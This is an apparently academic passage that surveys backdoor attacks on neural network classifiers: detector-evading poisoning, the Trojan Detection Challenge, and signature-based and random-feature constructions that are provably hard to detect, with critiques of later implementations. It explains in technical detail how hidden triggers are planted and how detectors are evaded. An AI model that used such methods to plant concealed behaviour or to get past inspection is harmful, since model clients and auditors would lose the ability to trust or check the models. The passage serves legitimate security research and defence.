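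Tan and Shokri put a white four-by-four square, the trigger, on 5% of the training images. They tested two kinds of image classifier, DenseNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs. Each pair in the table gives the ordinary backdoor first and adversarial embedding second. "Success" is the percentage of triggered images that the model still assigns to the attacker's class after the defender filters the data and retrains. The clustering score is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when clean and poisoned images are perfectly separated and about 0 when the separation is random.

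| Network and data | Poisoned images left by spectral filter | Success after spectral filter | Clustering score | Success after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% → 63.0% | 1.1% → 97.3% | 0.979 → 0.182 | 1.7% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.5% → 68.5% | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.997 → 0.271 | 0.0% → 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% → 46.9% | 1.5% → 97.3% | 0.998 → 0.0006 | 1.9% → 96.2% |
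| VGG, traffic signs | 0.6% → 54.4% | 0.3% → 90.3% | 0.997 → 0.642 | 1.1% → 74.3% |

The spectral filter went from catching at least 97% of the poisoned images to catching between 31% and 53%. Even those lower figures overstate how well it did, because by the rule that Tan and Shokri give, it should have discarded about 46% of the affected class on CIFAR-10 and 69% on the traffic signs. Discarding the same number of images at random would have caught about 46% and 69% of the poisoned ones, which is more than the filter caught in three of the four cases. In those three cases the poisoned images must have looked less unusual than the clean ones, so a defender who knew this could have looked for images that were too ordinary.

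These tests also gave the attacker an advantage that a real defender could deny. Both filters start with a network trained on the suspect data. In the tests, the attacker supplied that network and the defender retrained afterwards, but a defender who can retrain could also train the first network honestly. The data contains the same marked images as in the ordinary attack, so the signs of the backdoor would presumably return and the filters would work. Adversarial embedding is more useful against a client who has only the supplied network and uses its representations to screen incoming images.

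Tan and Shokri gave Neural Cleanse's repair step the real trigger, so they did not test the part that searches for it. Their trigger, a four-by-four square, is still a small patch, and nothing in their objective makes it harder to find.

### Hiding the trigger as well

Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, address both problems with an attack they call the Wasserstein Backdoor. They train a second network to produce a different trigger for each image, T(x) = x + g(x), so Neural Cleanse has no fixed patch to reconstruct. They allow this network to change each pixel value by at most 0.01.

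The trigger network also has to keep the representations of clean and triggered images close in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to become the other. In one dimension, it can be computed by sorting both sets, pairing the values in order and taking the root mean square of the differences. If three clean images have the values 0, 1 and 2 and three triggered ones have 1, 6 and 9, the differences are 1, 5 and 7 and the distance is 5. Unlike many other measures, Wasserstein distance still indicates which way to move the points when the two sets don't overlap.

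Representations have hundreds of dimensions, so Doan and colleagues project them onto one direction for each class and combine the distances. On CIFAR-10, they use ten directions in a 512-dimensional space. They chose directions that the classifier uses to tell classes apart, but a difference confined to the other 502 dimensions would not add to the penalty.

The clustering scores nevertheless fell to between 0.0002 and 0.101 on the same four combinations of network and data, lower than those for adversarial embedding in every case. The backdoor worked on at least 99.7% of triggered images, and CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94%, the same as for two rival attacks. The models also passed Neural Cleanse, with lower anomaly indices than clean models on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits.

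Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack can also evade detectors by running them during training, using an optional third term in its loss. To evade Neural Cleanse, the malicious code searches for a small patch that changes the model's answer, then trains the model to answer correctly when that patch is present. The second term of the loss keeps the real trigger working. After training, the smallest patch Neural Cleanse could find was larger than the one it found in a clean model. The evasion lowered main-task accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 points, to 68.2%, and the backdoor worked 99.94% of the time. A similar term evaded SentiNet, a detector that checks which part of an image the model relies on, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

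Even an attacker who can only poison the training data can defeat some of these filters. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) reports that the spectral filter found none of the poisoned images in most tests.

### Attackers and defenders take turns

The researchers who designed these attacks all tested them themselves, against detectors that already existed. A 2022 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference gave defenders a chance to respond. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition and its results ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor).

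In the evasive track, each team submitted 200 networks for reading handwritten digits, with backdoors that had to work at least 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on them and scored each team by the best detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. The AUROC was 94.1% for standard backdoors and 73.9% for the organisers' own evasive ones. The three best teams reduced this to 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%.

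The scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing the AUROC of two of the detectors below 50%, and a detector with an AUROC of 30% is as useful as one with 70% once its predictions are reversed. (The spectral filter may have failed on adversarial embedding in the same way.) The third detector, MNTD, feeds a network a set of chosen inputs and classifies the outputs. Its performance did fall to chance, even though the organisers trained it on the submitted networks.

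For the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to make new backdoored networks, mixed them with clean ones, and asked teams to tell them apart. Among established detectors, Neural Cleanse scored 60.3%, MNTD 49.8%, and ABS 49.0%. Two new detectors from the teams scored 100%, and a third scored 99.7%.

One of the perfect detectors classified the networks directly from their weights. In the competition's main detection track, the winning team had reached 99.98% using little more than summary statistics of each layer's weights. The evasive networks had passed a test of their behaviour but left plain evidence in their weights, so they were much closer to black-box undetectability than to white-box undetectability, in the terms used for Snoogle's classifier. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) later tried an even simpler classifier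 on the competition's networks.

The defenders could train on labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks made in the same way as the test networks, whereas a bank has one model from Snoogle and doesn't know what Snoogle's backdoors look like. Detecting a backdoor was also much easier than finding its trigger. On a separate set of backdoored networks, the best team's guess at the trigger's location overlapped the real one by only 28.4% (the shared area divided by the total area the two covered).

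### One detector or all of them

Attackers in the evasive track knew which detectors they had to beat. In the final round, the defenders acted second and chose tests the attackers had not trained against. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors gives little assurance of evading others.

An attacker can try to evade more tests by adding terms to the objective, but each term covers only what it measures. Tan and Shokri's discriminator is broader than a single statistic because it can learn to detect many kinds of difference, but it is a small three-layer network that examines one layer of the classifier. If it fails to separate clean from triggered images, a larger network might succeed, as might a test that examines the weights instead of the representations. A computationally undetectable backdoor has to survive every efficient test, including tests not yet invented.

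A detector that catches every known backdoor may fail on the next one, and a high benchmark score may only reflect how the organisers made the models. TrojAI, a US government programme that ran detection competitions from 2019, was still studying this problem when it ended. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists experiments on how far the submitted detectors had overfitted to the competition and how well they worked after small changes to a model's weights.

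In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues still used Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN as representative detectors. Against a new backdoor hidden in the weights, they reported a mean distinguishing advantage of only 0.12. The result doesn't show how well the newest detectors would do against adversarial embedding or the Wasserstein Backdoor, because the 2026 attack works differently and the most recent of the three detectors dates from 2023.

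Running more detectors can expose a backdoor, but even if they all fail, another efficient detector might succeed. To prove that none can, cryptographers use a reduction. They show how to turn any successful detector into a method for solving a problem that they believe no efficient algorithm can solve, such as forging a digital signature. If the problem is in fact that hard, the proof covers future detectors as well as existing ones.

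## A backdoor opened by a digital signature

Computers use digital signatures to check that a software update comes from its publisher. The publisher signs the update with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key doesn't help them make new signatures. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues used this asymmetry to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier.

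### What a signature guarantees

A signature scheme has three algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk. Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message m. Verify takes vk, m and σ, and either accepts or rejects.

In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the secret key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer computes 4⁷ and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check this signature by computing 16³, which leaves the message, 4, as the remainder. If the modulus, here 33, has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a feasible way to work out the secret key from the public one. But a forger can sign some messages without the secret key by picking a signature first, say 2, and calculating the message it fits, 2³ = 8. Practical schemes prevent this by scrambling the message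 before signing it.

The trick would ruin a backdoor, because any valid pair of message and signature activates it, even if the message is gibberish. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore need a strongly unforgeable scheme. In such a scheme, an efficient forger who knows vk and can request signatures on any messages has only a negligible chance of producing a valid pair they did not receive. Even a new signature on an old message counts as a forgery. Strongly unforgeable schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

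### A warm-up with parity checks

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler backdoor that uses no cryptography. The planter divides the d values of an input into n groups and picks a random secret bit for each group. An input passes a group's check if the group has an odd number of non-negative values and its bit is 1, or an even number and its bit is 0. The network gives its normal answer unless the input passes all n checks, in which case it outputs the sign of one particular value, which the planter can set either way.

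Suppose the groups are (2, −1, 3) and (−4, 5, −2) and the secret bits are 1 and 0. The first group has two non-negative values and the second has one, so both checks fail. Changing −1 to 1 and −4 to 4 raises the counts to three and two, so both checks pass. The planter flips at most n signs to pass the checks and one more to choose the output, so a trigger changes at most n + 1 values. Flipping a sign can change a value a lot, but the planter can usually choose a value close to zero in each group.

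If the secret bits are chosen at random, any given input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of passing by accident, which is less than one in 10³⁰ when n = 100. An inspector who can only query the network already has almost no chance of finding this backdoor, because each failed query rules out at most one of the 2ⁿ possible settings of the secret bits.

The backdoor is weak against someone who learns more than the network's answers. The secret bits are in the weights, so anyone who can read the weights can use the backdoor. Anyone who knows the groups can also recover the bits from a single triggered input by counting the non-negative values in each group.

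### Replacing the checks with a signature

The full construction replaces the parity checks with Verify, which needs only the public key. It splits each input into a signature σ of n bits, one bit y that sets the output, and everything else, w. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. To activate the backdoor, the key holder sets y, signs (w, y) and replaces σ in the input with the signature.

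A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose the lowest bits of 512 of these values hold a signature and the lowest bit of one more holds y. The signed message is y and all the remaining bits in the image, including the upper seven bits of the values that hold the signature. The trigger uses 513 values, or about 0.34% of them. About half of the 513 bits will already be right by chance, so only about 257 values change, each by 1.

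The signature backdoor suits Snoogle's loan classifier less well. Goldwasser and colleagues require inputs of more than n + 1 bits, and a requested amount stored as a 64-bit number cannot hold a 512-bit signature. For the backdoor to work, Snoogle would need a longer application form, perhaps with a scanned document attached.

Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already put a verifier inside a classifier in 2020, but as a defense. They designed a learning task in which genuine inputs carry signatures, so an attacker who alters an input can't make it look genuine.

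### Why queries don't find it

The backdoored classifier agrees with the original on every input that lacks a valid signature. A test limited to querying the model can therefore tell the two apart only if one of its queries contains a valid signature.

Suppose some efficient test managed this. A forger who knows vk could train an ordinary classifier, run the test on it, and use Verify to check each query. Any query that contained a valid signature would give the forger a forgery. The test's distinguishing advantage is therefore at most this forger's chance of success, which is negligible.

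The same argument holds for someone who has all the model's weights, including vk. Verification keys are public by design, so that person still can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ.

### Why seeing triggers doesn't help

Suppose a rival collects a hundred loan applications that Snoogle's service has altered. The rival can't trigger the backdoor by copying a signature from one application to another, because each signature covers the rest of its application. A backdoor is non-replicable if examples like these don't help anyone make new ones without the key.

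The exact definition has to allow for ordinary adversarial examples, which the rival might find anyway. It therefore compares two attackers who both know the whole backdoored model. Each tries to produce two inputs, x* and x̃*, that are close together but get different answers. One attacker can also ask for triggered versions of any inputs, but may not hand one of them back as x̃*. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with this extra help, there is an efficient attacker without it who succeeds just as often, up to a negligible difference. (Read literally, the rule has a loophole, since the attacker could submit a triggered input as x* and the untriggered original as x̃*. Banning triggered inputs from both positions closes it.)

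To prove that the signature backdoor meets this definition, Goldwasser and colleagues show how the unaided attacker can imitate the aided one. The unaided attacker generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into the model, and runs the aided attacker's algorithm on the result. The attacker can use the new signing key to supply every triggered input the algorithm requires. If the algorithm then produced a new input with a valid signature, it would have forged that signature, which almost never happens. So neither input in its final pair has a valid signature. On such inputs the altered model and the real one both behave exactly like h, so a pair that fools one also fools the other.

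If the honest classifier has no adversarial examples, nobody without the signing key can efficiently change the answer on even one input.

### What the weights reveal

A client that specified the architecture and then looked inside the network would find an extra component that checks signatures and can override the classifier. The client couldn't activate this component but could still remove it or reject the model, because a loan classifier has no legitimate use for it.

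Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version that might stand out less. It uses a scheme based on lattices, in which a signature is a string of bits σ that satisfies a set of equations of the form

m · Aᵢ · σ = yᵢ (mod q),

where the matrices Aᵢ and numbers yᵢ are part of the verification key. A network with four layers can check them:

1. Multiply every bit of the message by every bit of the signature.
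2. For each equation, add up these products with fixed weights, subtract yᵢ, and apply sin(πz/q) to the result z. This is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q.
3. Test whether each answer is close enough to zero.
4. Test whether all of them passed.

Adding this verifier alongside a classifier with at least four layers would not make the network deeper. But units that compute sines are unusual in image classifiers, and Goldwasser and colleagues say they can't prove that the backdoor is undetectable to someone with the weights. They left open whether a backdoor for a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Later work tries to hide the verifier through obfuscation.

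### Inputs that are not bits

The security of a signature scheme concerns messages and signatures made of bits, but neural networks accept any real numbers. The lattice equations are hard to solve in bits, as far as anyone knows. If σ can contain fractions, though, the equations for a given message are ordinary linear equations, which are easy to solve.

The threshold gates in the 2022 construction turn every number into a 0 or a 1 before the signature check, so no fractions reach it. Most modern networks use the ReLU function, max(x, 0), whose output changes continuously with its input, so no network of ReLUs can round every input to a bit. In a talk, Shamir (*Deep Neural Cryptography*) pointed out that a signature scheme may therefore stop being secure when a ReLU network verifies the signatures.

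He gave a small example of how much more someone can learn by submitting real numbers instead of bits. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 for the bits 101 and 0 for the seven other combinations. Someone who can only submit bits has to try the combinations one by one. Someone who can submit any numbers can start from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) each time and add 3 to a different value. The outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5, and the positive ones show where the 1s are. For n bits, this takes n queries, while searching with bits takes a number that grows like 2ⁿ.

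In the paper behind the talk, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) used such inputs to attack ReLU networks that compute AES, a standard cipher, and recovered the secret key every time. They also designed a protection that adds a few layers to the network to force the output to zero whenever an input is too far from being a bit. Shamir explained that, with this protection around a signature verifier, anyone who could find a forgery in real numbers could also find one in bits.

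That guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, recovered the first-round key from the protected AES network with 128 chosen queries. Their attack uses a number that the protective layers fail to round to a bit. Such a number exists in each of the four number formats they tested. They propose a fix for this attack, but whether the whole construction is secure in finite precision remains open. These results don't break the signature backdoor, because a signature verifier contains no secret key, but they do mean that the backdoor's proof may not hold for a verifier built from ReLUs.

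### Does the backdoor survive further training?

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that most natural versions of their backdoor would survive if an unsuspecting client fine-tuned the model. The client's data contains no valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every example. If the verifier ends in a threshold gate or a ReLU, small changes to its weights don't affect the output on these examples. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and training doesn't change them.

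They also prove a much broader theorem, that for any network N there is a network N′ that gives the same answers but that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss function. N′ consists of three copies of N and a final gate that takes a majority vote, outputting 1 if at least two copies do. Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Slightly changing a weight in the final gate has no effect either, because the copies always agree, so their votes add up to 0 or 3, while the gate's threshold is 3/2. A small change to any single weight therefore leaves the output unchanged, so every component of the gradient is zero.

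But the proof concerns networks of threshold gates, which have almost no gradient to begin with. A threshold gate outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches some number b, and 0 otherwise. With an input of 1, a weight of 2 and b = 1, it outputs 1, as it would with a weight of 1.9 or 2.1. A small change matters only if the sum is exactly b. Apart from such ties, a single copy of N already has a gradient of zero, which is why people don't train threshold networks by ordinary gradient descent. The extra copies handle ties and protect against a large change to any one weight.

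The majority vote would matter more if the copies contained ReLUs and had a threshold only at the end. But fine-tuning such a network would do nothing, and a client who saw that the loss never moved would have good reason to be suspicious. The client could also change the network in ways the theorem doesn't cover. Adding random noise to all the weights could flip two votes at once. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step, would keep changing them even when the gradient from the data is zero. The proof doesn't cover weight decay because it assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's answers.

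The informal argument about the verifier is more useful to an attacker than the theorem. It describes a case in which the backdoor does not change while the classifier keeps learning from the client's data, so nothing seems wrong.

### A working version for images

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the signature backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They believed theirs was the first study of its kind, but van Harskamp (2025) had already implemented two versions with different signature schemes in a master's thesis from March, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*.

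Ngo and colleagues built a system in which a decoder reads a message and a signature from the lowest bits of the raw image and passes them to a verifier that runs beside the network. They tested it with ResNet-18 and two signature schemes. Ed25519 signatures are 512 bits long, while signatures from Dilithium2, which is designed to resist quantum computers, are 19,360 bits long. At one bit per value, a Dilithium2 signature is too long for a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, but would take up about 13% of the values in a 224 by 224 image.

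The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. All the images carried a signature, but the backdoored model checks for it only in particular places.

| Images | Signature scheme | Clean model | Backdoored, signature misplaced | Backdoored, signature in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.29 | 92.29 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11 | 80.11 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11 | 80.11 | 1.03 |

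Some of these numbers are odd. ResNet-18 normally gets about 70% on ImageNet, and the paper doesn't say whether it used fewer classes or a more lenient score. The last column should be zero, because when the signature is valid, the published algorithm gives the top score to the class numbered one below the true label, which is always wrong.

A more serious problem is that Ngo and colleagues sign only a text of the attacker's choice and the image's true label, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues sign the rest of the input. Nothing in Ngo and colleagues' algorithm ties the text to the image, so anyone who obtained one triggered image could apparently copy its lowest bits into another image of the same size and activate the backdoor there. Ngo and colleagues repeat the 2022 proof of non-replicability, but it doesn't seem to apply to the system they built.

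The backdoor is also slow. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, decoding the message and signature made ResNet-18 take up to 25.8 times as long as the clean model. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues suggest decoding in parallel to reduce it. They timed the model with the backdoor activated, but the model has to check every image for a signature, so ordinary images should be slow too. The definition of black-box undetectability considers only a model's answers, so a client might still detect the backdoor by measuring how long the model takes to respond.

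The trigger is also fragile, since one wrong pixel stops it from working. Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker can supply raw images, because compressing or resizing an image would scramble its lowest bits. Random noise would also scramble them, and Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, discuss smoothing, a defence that relies on such noise. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code can make the signature withstand some noise.

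### The same mechanism as a watermark

Ngo and colleagues also propose using the verifier to prove who owns a model. The owner takes 100 images of handwritten digits, gives each one an arbitrary label computed from a secret key, and signs it. The model outputs these labels only if it also receives the signatures. When an auditor supplied the signatures, the model's outputs matched the owner's labels 100% of the time, compared with 14% for the CIFAR-10 model and 0% for the ImageNet model without them.

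Older watermarks train the model to memorize unusual examples. This can lower the model's accuracy, and the watermark may not survive fine-tuning. A separate verifier avoids both problems, but the proof that this watermark persists assumes that nobody changes the verifier. The threat that Ngo and colleagues describe includes a thief who steals the model itself, and who could then delete the verifier and keep the classifier. The watermark is safer if the thief can only query the model, although they could still train a copy on its answers, and the copy would not inherit the watermark.

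### No need to touch the training

Ngo and colleagues did not change how they trained their classifiers and attached the verifier separately. The 2022 construction also starts from a finished classifier and needs no training data, so the attacker doesn't have to train the model. Someone who can replace a model file on a download site could plant this backdoor in a model that an honest company trained on clean data. Even a perfect record of the training run would not expose the backdoor unless the client also checked that the file it received was the one the run produced.

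## A backdoor planted through the random numbers alone

A client who reads the weights can find the verifier that a signature backdoor adds to a network. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor that requires no added components. The provider runs the agreed algorithm on the client's data but tampers with the random numbers that the algorithm draws. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and training data. The proof covers only networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes.

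### A layer of random cosines

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced Random Fourier Features (RFF) in 2007 as a fast way to train a network with one hidden layer. For an input x with d coordinates, each hidden unit computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying each coordinate of x by the matching weight in g and adding the results. The algorithm draws every weight in g from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, draws b uniformly between 0 and 1, and then leaves them alone. Training chooses only the output weights w₁ to w_m, one for each of the m hidden units. The classifier's answer is the sign of

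w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

The random cosines are useful because they preserve information about which inputs are close together. If x and y are a distance r apart, the product φ(x)φ(y) averages ½e^(−2π²r²) over the random draws. Without the factor of ½, this similarity is 1 for identical inputs, 0.82 at a distance of 0.1, 0.29 at 0.25 and less than 0.01 at 0.5. With enough hidden units, the network can approximate a method that compares each new input with all the training examples, using much less computation.

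An honest first layer looks like noise whatever the data, so a client has no reason to expect any pattern in it.

### How one key flips every cosine

The provider first picks a secret vector k, the backdoor key. It then draws each g from a distribution in which ⟨g, k⟩ is almost always very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 7.5. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds k to the input. If ⟨g, k⟩ = n + ½ for some whole number n, then

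cos(2π(⟨g, x + k⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2πn + π) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

The term 2πn is a whole number of full turns, which has no effect, and the remaining π is a half turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Every cosine changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

A network with three hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Let the key be (1, 2), the input be (0.2, 0.1), and every b be zero.

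| Weight vector g | ⟨g, k⟩ | Cosine before | Cosine after adding the key | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.588 | −0.588 | 2 |
| (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.992 | −0.992 | −1 |
| (1.1, −0.8) | −0.5 | 0.637 | −0.637 | 1 |

The weighted sum goes from 0.82 to −0.82, and the answer from 1 to −1.

The argument works for any output weights, so the backdoor would remain even if a client discarded them and trained new ones on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a training method designed to make the output layer robust doesn't help. The backdoor would be less reliable if the sum had a constant term, because the constant would keep its sign while every other term flipped, and inputs whose other terms had a small sum would keep their old answer.

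In the actual construction, the products are only close to half-integers, so each cosine flips with a small error. If the output weights have length 1, these errors can shift the sum by at most about √m times the largest error in any product. An input is certain to flip only if its sum was further from zero than that. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the sum is always at least some minimum distance from zero on valid inputs, and make the errors small enough to keep the shift below that distance. If some inputs fall closer to the boundary, the attacker can flip those with ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples.

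### Gaussian pancakes

Anyone with the key can expose the backdoor by computing ⟨g, k⟩ for each hidden unit and checking whether the results are all near half-integers. The question is whether anyone can detect this pattern without the key.

If the weight vectors had only two coordinates, the backdoor would be easy to see on a graph. Honest vectors would form a round cloud, while backdoored ones would form parallel stripes at right angles to the key. In more dimensions the stripes become thin, flat layers, and cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The gap between layers is 1 divided by the length of the key, so a key of length 20 produces layers 0.05 apart. The layers show up only when the vectors are projected onto almost exactly the key's direction, because in any other direction they blur into an ordinary bell curve.

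The evidence that the layers are hard to find comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of n independent normal numbers. Either z is uniformly random between 0 and 1, or

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret direction, γ sets how quickly z cycles as y moves along it, e is a little random noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to decide which kind of pairs it received. Collecting the vectors y whose z is close to ½ gives the pancakes that Goldwasser and colleagues need, with γu as the key.

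Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ is at least 2√n and the noise is not too small, an efficient solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in n dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on finding these short vectors being hard. In 2022, Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues gave a simpler proof that doesn't involve a quantum algorithm.

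Spectral defences fail against the pancakes because the weight vectors vary about as much along the secret direction as along any other. Even before the lattice proof, researchers had shown that a broad class of methods based on statistical averages would need more than polynomial effort to solve closely related problems.

### The theorem and its proof

In Theorem 6.3 of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker can choose any whole number c. For inputs with d coordinates, the trigger changes at most d^(1/c) of them and has a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 2d^(1/(2c)). The backdoor works for any data distribution, given the assumption about sums near zero, and is white-box undetectable if the lattice problems are hard.

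The proof is a reduction. Suppose some efficient test could tell backdoored networks from honest ones. Then someone given a set of vectors that are either plain Gaussian or pancakes could use them as a first layer, draw the values of b, train the output weights on the data and run the test. The network would be backdoored if the vectors were pancakes and honest otherwise, so the test would distinguish the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage, which the hardness of CLWE rules out. Training the output layer doesn't require the key, so it can't reveal anything that the vectors did not.

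A client gains nothing by asking to see the random numbers, because they are already in the weights and no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly sampled ones. Even if the provider proved that it had run the right algorithm on the right data, the backdoor would survive unless the client also certified where the random numbers came from.

### The size of the hard problem

To limit the trigger to a few coordinates, the provider draws pancake samples in about d^(1/c) dimensions. It places their entries at randomly chosen positions in each weight vector and fills the remaining positions with numbers from an ordinary normal distribution. The key is zero at those remaining positions.

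Suppose inputs have 10,000 coordinates and c = 2. The trigger changes 100 of them and has length 2 × 10,000^(1/4) = 20, so each changed coordinate typically shifts by about 2. The proof depends on the difficulty of a CLWE problem in 100 dimensions, not 10,000.

| c | Coordinates changed | Euclidean length of trigger | Dimensions of the CLWE problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
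| 2 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | about 22 | 9.3 | about 22 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 |

The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't rule out an attack that takes an afternoon at 100 dimensions. For a rough comparison, ML-KEM, the US standard for lattice-based key exchange, uses dimensions from 512 to 1,024, although its problem and parameters are different. An auditor also doesn't know which of more than 10²⁴¹ possible sets of 100 coordinates the key uses. That may make detection much harder in practice, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

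A smaller trigger therefore means weaker evidence that nobody can find it. Goldwasser and colleagues claim triggers of about d^ε for a small ε, but with c = 4 the resulting problem has only ten dimensions.

### Running it on a laptop-sized problem

Van Harskamp claimed the first practical implementation of this backdoor in a 2025 thesis that also built signature backdoors. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues tested it in more detail in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026), using the standard Python numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy. Their main model had 64 input coordinates, 1,200 hidden units and a key that used 10 coordinates, and they trained it on 6,000 examples. It classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

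At first, adding the key flipped 86.9% of answers, well below the theorem's guarantee. The program had allowed the products ⟨g, k⟩ to differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1, and these errors added up across 1,200 units. After Collins and colleagues reduced the tolerance to 0.001, the key flipped at least 99.8% of answers. They also found a small gap in the original proof, whose rule for choosing the tolerance doesn't always give a small enough value. Choosing a smaller tolerance fixes the proof.

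The simplest way to produce the weight vectors is to draw them from a normal distribution and discard any whose product with the key is too far from a half-integer. With a tolerance of 0.1, about one in five is kept. With the stricter rule and a key of 32 or more coordinates, making 1,200 vectors would take tens of millions of draws. Collins and colleagues therefore worked out a direct method that picks a layer at random and then a point within it, so no draws are discarded.

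They compared backdoored and clean models using six tests. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence of a difference.

| Test | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.001, direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Do the first-layer weights follow a normal distribution? (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | p = 0.394 | p = 0.981 |
| The same question, with another test (Shapiro–Wilk) | p = 0.178 | p = 0.276 |
| Does the first layer vary unusually in any direction? (Marchenko–Pastur) | No outliers | No outliers |
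| Are the output scores distributed differently? | p = 0.081 | p = 0.270 |
| Does one class come up more often? | p = 0.737 | p = 0.797 |
| Is the spread of confidence different? | p = 0.306 | p = 0.875 |

None of the tests found the backdoor, but they may have been too weak to find it. Collins and colleagues tried to rule this out by running the tests on two clean models, and again found no difference. That measures only false alarms, because two clean models come from the same distribution and even an excellent test should find no difference between them. Planting a cruder backdoor and checking that the tests caught it would have been more informative.

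They also varied the size of the key from 5 to 40 coordinates and the size of the input from 64 to 128, expecting detection to get easier as the key took up a larger share of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof suggests that detection could instead get harder, since a key with more coordinates gives a CLWE problem with more dimensions. The backdoor should be weakest with 5 key coordinates out of 64, because an auditor could try all of the roughly 7.6 million possible choices of coordinates and search a five-dimensional space for each. None of the six tests includes this kind of search.

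Collins and colleagues state that they chose these sizes for convenience and that their results do not show the sizes to be cryptographically secure. Their experiment does show that someone with ordinary programming skills can build the backdoor and that it works as the derivation predicts.

### One triggered input gives the key away

Every trigger is the same vector, so the first customer of Snoogle's profile-cleaning service could recover the key by comparing their loan application before and after cleaning. They could then clean applications for friends or set up a competing service. With the signature backdoor, seeing even a hundred cleaned applications would not help them clean another.

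The same customer could also expose Snoogle, because a bank with the key could compute ⟨g, k⟩ for all the hidden units and see the half-integers. Collins and colleagues also mention that a bank that keeps its applications on file might notice the same difference recurring between otherwise unrelated ones. The proof of undetectability doesn't cover either risk, because it concerns an inspector who has the model and the training data but no triggered inputs.

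### When the first layer also learns

Most neural networks start from random weights, but training then adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof doesn't cover networks trained this way, and they call the construction a proof of concept. They also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, based on a different hard problem. In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann still described white-box undetectable backdoors as possible for "a limited class of models".

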